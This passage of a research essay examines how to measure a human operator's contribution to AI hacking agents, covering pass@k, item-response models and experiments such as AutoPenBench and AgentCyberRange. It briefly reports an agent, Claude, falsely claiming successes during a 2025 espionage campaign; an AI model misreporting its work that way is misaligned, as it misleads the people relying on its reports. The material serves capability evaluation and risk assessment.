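Cover@τ also fits the practical definition of a ceiling given earlier, in which a target is out of reach if p is below a threshold that would matter to an attacker. But a few attempts aren't enough to tell reliably which side of the threshold p is on. AISI's two-in-five rule, in effect an estimate of Cover@0.4, has this weakness.

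The objection about guessing is weaker for hacking than for mathematics, because a flag is usually too long to guess and an agent that breaks into a system by luck has still broken into it. Luck matters more when the tester wants to know whether the agent would succeed on a similar system.

### Recognising a success

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples. When an improved version of Codex generated 100 samples per problem, using the tests to pick a program solved 77.5% of the problems. Picking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, not much better than the 37.7% solved with a single sample.

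Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, criticizes pass@k more broadly in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. He calls it "exponentially forgiving" because even rolling a six on a die has a pass@10 of about 83%. He accepts the metric for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop.

Some intrusions come close to meeting those conditions, because an attacker can often easily check whether a password works. But agents sometimes report successes that didn't happen, as Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and wrongly reports success in half of its failures. Pass@k would approach 100% as attempts increase, but a script that stops at the first reported success would end with a real one only 46% of the time (0.30 out of 0.65), however many attempts it is allowed.

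Pass@k hides the contribution of an operator who mainly checks the agent's claims, because it effectively gives the agent alone a perfect checker. To measure that contribution, the tester can run the agent with the best automatic checker an attacker could plausibly have, and count an attempt as the final result only if the checker accepts it.

### Operators who remember earlier attempts

Both metrics assume that attempts on a target are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated attempts with the same operator break that assumption, because the operator remembers the earlier ones.

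Suppose that with an operator's help, an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a target on each attempt until it first succeeds, after which the operator knows the way in and every attempt succeeds. Ten attempts with the same operator would produce about 7.7 successes on average, compared with 3 if each attempt had a new operator.

| Measure | Fresh operator each time | Same operator, ten attempts |
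|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Estimated pass@2 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Estimated all-2-succeed rate | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The operator's memory can't help before the first success, so the chance of at least one success in the first two attempts is still 0.51. The formula gives 0.90 because it treats the ninth and tenth attempts as interchangeable with the first two. An operator who also learns from failures would distort the estimates further.

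Using a different operator for each attempt removes the effect of memory but changes what the test measures. Suppose half of all operators can always get the agent into a target and the other half never can. If an attacker can call on eight operators chosen at random and each makes one attempt, pass@8 is 0.996 and the all-8-succeed rate is 0.004. If the attacker has only one operator, also chosen at random, both rates are 0.5, however many attempts that person makes.

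A tester interested in an attacker with one operator can treat each operator's whole series of attempts as the unit of analysis. Each operator makes up to k attempts on a target, and the tester records which attempt first succeeds. The share of operators who have succeeded by each attempt forms a curve that includes the effect of learning. For a fair comparison, the agent working alone should be allowed to keep notes between attempts. Otherwise, the tester would credit the operator with the benefit of simply having a memory.

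### Whether reliability rises with capability

More capable agents don't necessarily leave operators with less to do. If agents gain new abilities faster than they become reliable, they will succeed against many targets only some of the time, and operators will have many opportunities to raise their reliability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose steadily, but their overall measure of reliability, which also covers how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, among other things, improved only slightly. Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same research, reports that every model had a substantial gap between pass@k and the all-k-succeed rate, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models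 have more ways to approach a task.

A simpler explanation for part of this may be how consistency is scored. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate, and then average over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the ten-target example, the agent scores 0.52 alone, 0.65 with Operator A and 0.27 with Operator B. The score falls with Operator B because the agent usually succeeds on targets where it had always failed. A larger model that begins to solve harder tasks could lose consistency in the same way without becoming less reliable on anything it could already do.

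The tasks in that research were customer service and open-ended reasoning. In hacking, the gap between the two metrics varies by target. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went straight from never succeeding to always succeeding, so there was no gap. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated pass@2 (at least one success in two attempts) of 0.87 but only a 0.33 chance of succeeding both times, so an operator could still make that model considerably more reliable.

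## Item-response models of where the operator's help falls

Pass@k and the all-k-succeed rate treat each target separately and then average the results. An item-response model puts agents and targets on a single scale and predicts an agent's chance of success on any target from the gap between the agent's ability and the target's difficulty. A tester can then add an operator to the model and ask whether help on middling targets differs in kind from help on very hard ones.

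An operator who raises an agent's ability by the same amount on every target will seem to make it more reliable on middling targets and to do almost nothing on very hard ones. Another operator might help the agent compromise very hard targets without changing its performance on the rest. The simplest item-response model can give both operators the same score. A model that lets the operator's effect vary by target can distinguish them, but its estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the targets that the agent never compromises.

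### One scale for agents and targets

Item-response models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Georg Rasch published the simplest one in 1960. It uses the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when p is higher and negative when p is lower. In Rasch's model:

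log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

An agent whose ability equals a target's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 88% of the time if its ability is 2 higher than the difficulty, and 12% of the time if its ability is 2 lower.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies this model to AI agents. Each agent (an AI model together with its scaffold) has one ability, each task has one difficulty, and the predicted chance of success depends only on the gap between them. The fitted model described the observed results well. Given a random success and a random failure from those results, it assigned the success the higher chance about 94% of the time.

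One ability number per agent is still a simplification. In *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), 11 agents tried to find and repair security weaknesses in software, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average success rates, 67% and 64%, but Claude Opus 5.5 passed some attempts and failed others on 66 tasks, compared with only 44 for GPT-6 Astra. If one ability number were enough, these counts should also have been similar.

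Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. With only four attempts per task, some of those differences must be due to chance.

More flexible versions of the model allow for such differences. *SecProbe* (2026), another test of coding agents on security problems, tried one in which each agent has its own strengths by programming language and problem type. The agents' rankings were relatively stable across versions. But an analysis of operators needs the model to be right about particular targets, and because rankings reflect overall ability, they can be right even if the model is wrong about those targets.

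### The operator as a constant shift

The simplest way to include an operator is to add a fixed amount to the agent's ability whenever one is present. *Agent psychometrics* treats scaffolds in a similar way, as *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. The operator would be a third part:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + operator's shift

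The same shift has very different effects on the success rate, depending on where the agent starts. This table shows a shift of 2.

| Agent alone (p) | Log-odds alone | Log-odds with operator | With operator (q) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.20 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.60 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −4.91 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

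With ten attempts per condition, a tester would easily notice the change in success probability from 0.5 to 0.88. On a target with p = 0.001, the tester would probably see ten failures without the operator and ten with the operator, and would conclude that the operator made no difference.

In the ten-target example, Operator A's effect is close to a constant shift in log-odds. Success rates on the first seven targets rise by 0.1 to 0.4, but the log-odds on targets 3 to 7 all rise by between 1.4 and 2.2. A single shift of 1.8, which multiplies the odds of success by about six, nearly reproduces Operator A's results.

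| Target | Agent alone | With Operator A | Change in log-odds | Predicted by a shift of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | infinite | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | infinite | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.40 |

The changes on the first two targets are infinite only because the example sets the assisted success rate to exactly 1. If the true rates were 0.98 and 0.96, ten attempts on each target would still produce twenty successes more than half the time.

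Operator B's effect is far from a constant shift in log-odds. The agent alone has a success rate of zero on the last three targets, which has no finite log-odds, so this calculation assumes a 0.001 chance on each. Operator B's effect is then a shift of 8.3 on target 8, which raises the success rate to 0.8, and shifts of 7.8 and 6.9 on targets 9 and 10. Operator B has no effect on the other seven targets, but a constant shift of 8.3 would raise the success rate on target 7 from 0.1 to more than 0.99.

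A tester who assumes a constant shift will miss this difference. Suppose the tester estimates the difficulties from many agent-alone attempts, then estimates one shift for each operator. In Rasch's model, once the difficulties are known, the ability estimate depends only on the total number of successes. Operators A and B produce the same total, so each gets a shift of about 1.8.

For Operator B, the fitted model predicts a success rate of about 0.85 on target 4 and about 0.006 on target 8, but the true rates are 0.5 and 0.8. The tester would discover the mistake by comparing predictions with results on each target. Reporting only the estimated shift would be no more informative than reporting the average success rate.

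### Whether the two contributions differ in kind

For an operator like A, the two contributions differ only in how difficult the targets are relative to the agent's ability. Suppose a new version of the agent has 5 more units of ability, which raises its chance of success on one target from 0.1% to 13%. An operator with a shift of 2 used to add 0.6 percentage points to the success rate on that target, and the same help now adds 39. If the agent keeps improving, the operator's contribution shrinks again as the agent's own success rate approaches 100%. A shift of 2 adds most when the agent alone succeeds about 27% of the time.

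A constant shift can also raise the practical ceiling, which depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. On a target with p = 0.004, the agent alone has a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A shift of 2 raises p to about 0.03 and the ten-attempt chance to about 25%. So an operator who gives the same general help on every target may bring a few more within reach, even if that help raises the single-attempt success rate on each by only a few percentage points.

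The operator's help also matters more on very hard targets than the single-attempt gains suggest. When p is small, a shift of 2 multiplies p by about seven. On a target with p = 0.001, the agent needs an average of 1,000 attempts to succeed alone and about 136 with the operator. At $85 per attempt, the expected cost falls from $85,000 to less than $12,000, before paying the operator. The attacker's budget determines whether this makes the target newly reachable.

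Operator B's contribution differs in kind, because no single improvement in ability could produce it. Advice such as "check your last result before continuing" might improve an agent's chances on most targets by a similar amount, but a missing password helps only on targets that need it, where it may determine whether the agent succeeds. A tester can estimate how the operator's shift varies with difficulty. If the shift is much larger on hard targets than on easy ones, the operator is supplying something that a modest general improvement in the agent would not replace.

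### Letting the operator's effect vary by target

Researchers who run randomised trials face the same problem when a treatment affects some test questions more than others. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, fitted a model with a separate treatment effect for every question, or "item". They used 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials in education, economics and health, with 5.8 million responses in total. With targets as items and the operator as the treatment, their model becomes:

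log-odds of success on target i = θ + bᵢ + (δ + ζᵢ) × T

- θ is the agent's ability.
- bᵢ is the target's easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed.
- T is 1 if an operator is present and 0 if not.
- δ is the operator's average shift.
- ζᵢ is the extra shift on target i, which may be negative.

In the model, b and ζ follow normal distributions across targets, with standard deviations σ_b and σ_ζ and correlation ρ. If σ_ζ is zero, the operator has the same effect on every target and the model reduces to a constant shift. In the original version, ability also varies from person to person.

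A positive correlation ρ means the operator adds more on easy targets, and a negative one means the operator adds more on hard targets. If ρ is near zero, the shift doesn't rise or fall steadily with difficulty, though it may still vary for other reasons. For Operator B, with p = 0.001 on the last three targets, the correlation across the ten targets is −0.93.

Gilbert and colleagues found both patterns in the trials they analysed, with ρ ranging from nearly −1 to nearly 1. ρ tended to be similar for different outcomes of the same programme. For example, one education programme in Ghana helped most with the easiest questions in mathematics, English and the local language. A reading programme in the United States helped more with harder material. There is therefore no general reason to expect help to be spread evenly over difficulty, so a tester has to measure the correlation for each kind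 of operator.

Gilbert and colleagues work in log-odds because a constant effect on ability looks uneven in percentage points, which they regard as a statistical artefact. For the owner of a target, though, the unevenness is real, because what matters to them is the change in probability, and the same operator adds much more risk to a target with p = 0.3 than to one with p = 0.001. Log-odds are useful for estimating the operator's effect, which can then be converted to probabilities to work out the consequences.

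Ignoring differences between targets can mislead a tester in two ways. It can make the average effect look too certain, because another set of targets might have given a different average. If V is the variance of the estimated effect under a constant-shift model and I is the number of targets, the corrected standard error is:

√(V + σ_ζ² / I)

In the most extreme of the 75 datasets, the corrected standard error was more than four times the uncorrected one. More attempts or more operators reduce V, but only more targets reduce the second term. For Operator B, σ_ζ is about 3.7, so with ten targets the standard error can't fall below about 1.2, however many attempts the tester makes.

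Even moderate variation can make an apparently clear result statistically insignificant. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, an effect of 0.3 with an uncorrected standard error of 0.1 would lose significance on a ten-item test if σ_ζ were above 0.37.

The other mistake is to attribute a difference between targets to a difference between agents. Suppose a weak agent succeeds 50% of the time on an easy target and 2% on a hard one, while a strong agent succeeds 98% and 50% of the time. An operator raises both agents' log-odds of success by 2 on the hard target and gives no help on the easy one. The strong agent's success rate on the hard target rises from 50% to 88%, but the weak agent's rises only from 2% to 13%.

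A model with one shift per agent would estimate the operator's effect at about 0.4 for the weak agent and 1.8 for the strong one. The tester might conclude that stronger agents make better use of operators, even though both agents had the same help on the same target. Total scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Gilbert and colleagues recommend using the result on each item to fit a model that allows for both.

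The model has an advantage when attempts are few, because it needs only two extra parameters, σ_ζ and ρ, to describe how the effect varies, and it pulls extreme estimates for single targets towards the average. This works less well if operators fall into sharply different patterns. Operator B's shifts, for example, cluster at zero and around 7 or 8, which a normal distribution describes badly.

A tester also shouldn't calculate ρ directly from the observed log-odds. If the agent has bad luck working alone on a target, both the target's difficulty and the operator's effect look larger than they are. This creates a negative correlation even for an operator whose true shift is constant, much as reusing the same attempts to classify targets exaggerates ceiling-raising help. Fitting the whole model at once accounts for this noise if the model's other assumptions are reasonable.

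### Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

A tester can avoid some of this circularity by measuring difficulty without using the agent's results. The best-known method uses the time that a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, timed people on software and research tasks and then modelled each agent's success as follows:

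log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles Rasch's model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, but t is measured on people and each agent has its own β.

This gives every target a position on the scale, even if no agent has compromised it. Some evidence suggests that the position is meaningful. *Agent psychometrics* cites a finding that difficulties estimated from agents' results rise linearly with the logarithm of human completion time.

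The formula also translates an operator's shift into task length. Kwa and colleagues found that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, was 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizon. Going from 50% to 80% success is a change of 1.39 in log-odds. If a change of 1.39 is worth a factor of about 5 in task length, a shift of 2 is worth a factor of about 10. An operator of that strength would let an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks do equally well on ten-hour tasks. (These figures come from software tasks and from models released by early 2025, so current hacking agents may have a different slope.)

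Comparing the 50% and 80% horizons gives a rough test of where the operator's help falls. A shift that is the same at every task length multiplies both horizons by the same factor. An operator who helps more on long tasks makes success fall less steeply with length, which lengthens the 50% horizon by a larger factor than the 80% horizon. If most of the help is on short tasks, the 80% horizon grows by the larger factor. But an operator like B, who opens the hardest targets and leaves middling ones alone, could make success rise again at the longest tasks, and neither horizon would describe that pattern properly.

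The time a task takes a human only approximates its difficulty for an agent. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that took humans the same time varied widely in difficulty for models. The time also depends on the person. On a set of real software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

For hacking, AISI measured human times for a little over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more, and these had few measured times. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. No operator could have improved on that success rate, and the results couldn't show where the agent's success would start to fall.

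If an agent fails on a target far more often than the time people take on it would predict, the target may require something that people find easy and the agent lacks. Such targets are good places to look for operator help that goes beyond a constant shift.

### Targets without a success

When an agent fails every attempt at a task, its own results can't give a finite estimate of the task's difficulty, because the log-odds of a zero success rate is minus infinity. A finite estimate has to come from other agents' results or from the model's assumptions. Sometimes the other agents have all failed too. In CWE-bench, 20 of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent, so each of those tasks has a record of 44 failures. Every task had a reference solution, so these failures don't show that the tasks were impossible.

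Many testers use a prior, a distribution describing what they expect before seeing the data. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), for example, gives abilities and difficulties normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Such priors keep the estimates finite, but when a target has no successes, the choice of prior can determine its estimated difficulty.

If an agent with a known ability of 0 fails ten times on a target, the target's most probable difficulty and the success rate it implies depend on the standard deviation of the difficulty prior.

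| Standard deviation of prior | Estimated difficulty | Implied success rate alone | Estimated gain if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.005 | 0.49 |

The same ten failures fit a target that the agent compromises one time in six and one that it compromises one time in 200. If an operator then gets the agent in on half of its attempts, the choice of prior has little effect on the estimated gain but changes its interpretation. The operator needed a shift of 1.6 with the narrow prior, about the same as Operator A's, and 5.2 with the wide one. A tester should repeat the analysis with several priors and report how the result changes.

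A mixture model may fit better if some targets are impossible for the agent. It divides targets into a class with a success rate of exactly zero and one with a higher rate, then estimates the chance that each target belongs to the first class. *HSPR* (2026), a method for estimating the benchmark scores of software agents, uses a prior of this form to set the starting values for its tasks.

This fits the original definition of the two contributions but still depends on assumptions. Suppose a tester expects 30% of targets to be impossible. If success rates on the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after ten failures on a target, the chance that it is impossible rises to more than 80%. If instead 40% of the possible targets have success rates below 0.01, the chance rises to only about 43%.

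### Repeated runs are not new test-takers

Exam statisticians usually have results from hundreds or thousands of students. A tester who runs one agent 100 times has repeated attempts by the equivalent of one student, so the runs can't be treated as results from 100 students. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two levels of sampling. The tester first draws a task, which has its own success rate for that agent, and then draws attempts that succeed at that rate. More attempts give a better estimate of the agent's rate on that task, but they don't show how other agents would do.

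With only one agent, the tester can't distinguish a target that is hard in general from one that is hard only for that agent. An operator might seem especially good at hard targets when the targets are easy for most agents and the operator is only correcting one model's odd habit. Likewise, a hundred sessions with one operator give a good estimate of that person's effect but little evidence about operators in general.

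Item-response models can also be unreliable when fitted to results from only a few AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four ways of fitting item-response models, using results simulated under 18,000 conditions and based on six widely used benchmarks. Standard methods could become too slow on large benchmarks. Faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Hacking tests often meet both conditions, because they cover only a handful of agents and a few of those are very strong.

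Most item-response models also assume that, once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. The assumption clearly fails if a tester treats the milestones of a cyber range as separate items, because an agent stuck at the fourth milestone never gets to attempt the fifth. An operator who gets the agent past the fourth would seem to have helped with all the later ones.

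### The study of 667 people

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) applied an item-response model to results from 667 people who answered reasoning questions alone and with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, they estimated that GPT-4o raised people's success rate by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

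Their model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), describes further results from the study. Two abilities predicted the answers better than one did, so people who were good at the questions were not always equally good at using AI to answer them.

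Two results bear on whether help differs in kind between easy and hard items. People did better with the AI than alone even on items the AI could not solve by itself, with an estimated effect of 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If that is in log-odds, as is usual in such models, it would raise a 30% success rate to about 49%. People who improved more on these items also tended to improve more on items the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80.

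Riedl and Rosas also found that letting the benefit depend on the combination of person and difficulty did not improve their model's predictions. They report that the test had an 80% chance of detecting such a dependence even if it was only 16% as large as the main effect. The data therefore fit a general skill at working with AI that adds a similar amount in log-odds across difficulties, which is closer to Operator A than to Operator B.

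People changed a wrong answer to a right one on 31 to 38% of the hardest items and 17 to 19% of the easiest. This difference is consistent with a constant shift, because people initially get fewer easy items wrong and so have fewer to correct.

The significance of the first result depends on the rule for deciding which items the AI "could not solve", which Riedl and Rosas don't give. The study's two models and subject areas match those of *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a public dataset built from 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It contains 50 unaided answers from each model to each question. If Riedl and Weidmann used these answers and required all 50 to be wrong, the 95% upper bound on the AI's success rate would be about 0.06 per item. If they only required most answers to be wrong, the AI might have solved many of the "unsolvable"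 items fairly often.

The multiple-choice format is a further complication, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Getting 50 out of 50 wrong would suggest that it consistently prefers a wrong option. A person who recognises that option as wrong can rule it out, which improves a guess from one in four to one in three. That is a shift of 0.4 in log-odds, half the size of the reported effect. People may also have improved partly because they had already tried the question alone and were getting a second look. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy if the AI brings out knowledge that the person already had, but a second look could help without any AI.

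Whatever the rule was, the baseline was the person alone, as in an uplift study, so the 0.80 measures the AI's contribution rather than the person's.

ChatBench shows how much the baseline matters. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone, so the person's contribution was negative when measured against the AI. Chang and colleagues found that people sometimes caught the AI's mistakes but also introduced ambiguity, for example by leaving out part of the question.

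The AI's own success rate on a question also did not reliably predict the pair's. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, but Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if people had made no difference to the AI's accuracy. Adding the person's success rate without the AI to the prediction raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each question had only a few conversations, but the variation is still a reason not to assume that an operator adds the same shift on every target.

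Neither dataset involved hacking. People answered short multiple-choice questions, and most were not directing an agent through a long task. An operator in an intrusion can watch the agent's work, interrupt it and supply access or tools, and one intervention may determine whether the agent reaches any of the later steps. A constant shift might describe the effect of general advice in that setting, but the study of 667 people gives little reason to expect it to describe the effect of supplying a missing password.

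## Hacking experiments that compare agents with and without an operator

Experiments show fairly clearly that a person's help can greatly increase the number of targets a hacking agent compromises. They provide much less evidence about whether that help raised the agent's ceiling or its reliability. Most include only one to three attempts per target in each condition, and some also change the agent's model or software when they add a person.

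### One attempt per target in AutoPenBench

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) contains 33 small targets, each with a known weakness and a hidden flag. Twenty-two are teaching exercises, and 11 reproduce publicly documented weaknesses in real software. An agent running GPT-4o attempted them alone and then with a person's help.

| Type of target | Targets | Solved alone | Solved with help |
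|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Real-world weaknesses | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| **All** | **33** | **7** | **21** |

The success rate rose from 21% to 64%. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so the 21% doesn't indicate what today's agents can do alone, but the experiment's design is still useful.

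The person gave the agent one sub-task at a time. The agent worked on it without help, wrote a short report when it finished or ran out of steps, and waited for the next instruction. Some instructions were general, such as telling the agent to keep looking for a weak setting. Others corrected a specific error, for example by telling the agent that it had misused a program and did not yet have the access it needed.

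Gioacchini and colleagues name most of the targets that the agent solved or failed, so we can split the gain into ceiling-raising and reliability-raising contributions. With help, the agent solved the same six exercises it had solved alone, and seven more. It solved one real-world target alone and eight with help. If that one is among the eight, all 14 extra successes were on targets the agent had failed alone. The ceiling-raising contribution would then be 14/33, or 0.42, and the reliability-raising contribution would be zero.

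But the design almost guarantees this result. The main comparison appears to have used one attempt per target in each condition, and an agent that succeeds in its only attempt has no room to improve. With a single attempt per condition, the measured reliability-raising contribution is always zero or negative, even for an operator whose only effect is to improve reliability.

A single failure is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because the 95% upper bound on p is 0.95. An agent that succeeded 21% of the time on every target alone, and 64% of the time with help, would produce about the same totals, and all of that gain would be in reliability. This extreme case is unlikely, because an assisted agent with a 64% chance on every target would have only about a 7% chance of solving all six of the exercises that the agent had solved alone. But many intermediate cases fit the results as well as a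 pure ceiling effect does.

One of the 14 extra successes can be checked against repeated runs. Gioacchini and colleagues reran two targets ten times each with the agent alone. The agent solved the easiest target every time. It had failed the other target alone in the main comparison and then solved it with help, but in the reruns it exploited the weakness in 4 of 10 attempts. Help on that target therefore raised reliability, probably by no more than about 0.6, although the main comparison would class it as ceiling-raising.

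Gioacchini and colleagues did not rerun the other 13, but their descriptions of the failures offer some clues. On one cryptography target, the agent alone recovered the right answer but left off the last two characters, which looks like a mistake it would sometimes avoid. On the real-world targets, it identified the right weakness about half the time but completed only one attack. Other failures look more like a ceiling on what the agent can do alone. For example, it failed to find a less common type of network service by itself but found one with help.

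The agent's software also differed between the conditions. The assisted agent cleared its working memory after each sub-task and kept only its report. Gioacchini and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to this clearing of memory and partly to the smaller steps. To isolate the person's contribution, a tester could give the same software a fixed list of sub-tasks to complete alone. If it did as well as the assisted agent, the person's judgement would have added nothing.

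### Two more solves out of five

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* reports a live contest with more agent-alone attempts per challenge. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges for a 24-hour university competition and gave them to human teams and to 12 combinations of agent and model. The best combination, a proprietary agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and would have come second among the human teams.

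The agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with cost limits of $3, $5 and $10. Its developers then reran it on the five challenges it had failed, watching it work and intervening when they saw fit. It solved two of them, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place. The 800-point gain means that one of the two was an easy challenge and the other a medium one.

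The operators' ceiling-raising contribution is 2/17, or about 0.12, at face value, but more attempts by the agent alone might have achieved as much. Three attempts at a target with p = 0.2 all fail 51% of the time. If p had been 0.2 on all five challenges, three more attempts at each would have solved 2.4 of them on average, slightly more than the developers did. The same selection of unlucky failures makes the 2025 CSAW results hard to interpret.

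Three attempts with different budgets may also provide less evidence than three with equal budgets. If the agent needs at least $6 to solve a challenge, its first two attempts could not have succeeded, so only the third failure is informative.

None of the 12 combinations solved any of these five challenges, which makes a ceiling more plausible. The next two best combinations, which solved 11 and 10 challenges overall, also had up to three attempts at each. If every attempt by the top three combinations had a 0.2 chance of solving a given challenge, all nine would fail only 13% of the time. Human teams also did poorly on the five, with about 2% solving each of two challenges and none solving the other three.

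The missing control, repeating the three attempts on all five challenges with the same limits, would have cost at most $90. The study reports no budget for the assisted attempts, so a fair comparison would also need to record how much the agent spent with its developers present and allow it the same amount alone.

In one of the two successes, described earlier, a person ended the agent's cycle of running and fixing code and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The cycle began because the test machine had no display for the program the agent was trying to run. The person told the agent to study the code instead and later suggested looking at more of it. The agent did the remaining analysis itself.

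Two other agents, on what appears to be the same challenge, found the last piece of data they needed but could not process it. If the agent had a display and the missing file but still failed alone, the advice about where to look would be a good candidate for ceiling-raising help.

This experiment could not detect reliability-raising help. The developers helped only on the five failures, and an attempt ended as soon as the agent found a flag, so it is unknown whether the agent would solve the other 12 challenges every time or only occasionally. The study also reports no reruns of the two assisted successes. By the 95% standard used for failures, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 0.05.

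The person who wrote the contest's challenges reviewed a sample of its logs and compared how far people and agents had got. On the hardest challenge in the sample, which involved data from an unfamiliar hardware device, one strong team working with a chat assistant completed the first part and got further than any agent had alone. On an easier coding challenge, the same team only pasted in the description, and its assistant did no better than the autonomous agents. Two logs are too few to measure an effect, but they suggest that what people told the assistant mattered more than whether they were present.

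### Three attempts with and without hints

A better design repeats the attempts both with and without an operator. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, using written hints in place of a live operator. It tested six agents on 110 weaknesses in 15 web applications and on eight simulated company networks, with three attempts per agent at each of three hint levels.

These are the results for the strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex software.

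| Setting | Hints | Average success rate | Solved at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | None | 16% | 28% |
| Web applications | Where each weakness is | 32% | 47% |
| Web applications | Where it is and its type | 33% | 44% |
| Networks | None | 32% | 44% |
| Networks | Map of the network | 33% | 44% |
| Networks | Map and specific weaknesses | 46% | 68% |

The two right-hand columns correspond to pass@1 and pass@3. The fullest hints raised pass@3 more than pass@1 in 11 of the 12 combinations of agent and setting, though only barely in one. The hints must therefore have helped mostly on targets that the agents seldom compromised without them. If they had mainly turned frequent successes into near-certain ones, the gain would have shrunk with more attempts.

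If hints raise an agent's success rate on a target from 0.05 to 0.20 per attempt, they add 0.15 to its chance of success in a single attempt and about 0.35 to its chance of succeeding at least once in three. All of this gain is reliability-raising, because the agent sometimes succeeds without hints. With only three attempts, however, the results would look much like those for a target on which the agent never succeeds alone (p = 0).

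Working alone and without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web weaknesses across three attempts, but it found 14 of those in only one attempt. On average, each attempt found about five weaknesses that the other two missed. A fourth attempt would probably have found a few more, so GPT-5.5 was probably capable of finding some of the 79 weaknesses it never found.

Retrying also worked nearly as well as giving hints. On the networks, GPT-5.5 solved 46% of the tasks in an average attempt with the fullest hints, and 44% at least once in three attempts without any. An attacker who can make three attempts might therefore gain little from the hints. This is uncertain because the hints may have helped with different tasks from the ones that retrying solved, and Liu and colleagues do not break the rates down by target.

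The value of information also depended on what the agent lacked. Averaged over the six agents, the share of tasks solved at least once did not change with a network map, but rose by 13 percentage points when details of specific weaknesses were added to the map. In the web applications, knowing the location of the weaknesses added 12 points, and knowing their type added only 3 more.

The web result probably reflects the number of steps spent searching. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the weaknesses that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those that were six away. Each attempt was limited to 150 steps for a whole application, so a hint about location left more steps for the attack. A higher step limit might have had a similar effect.

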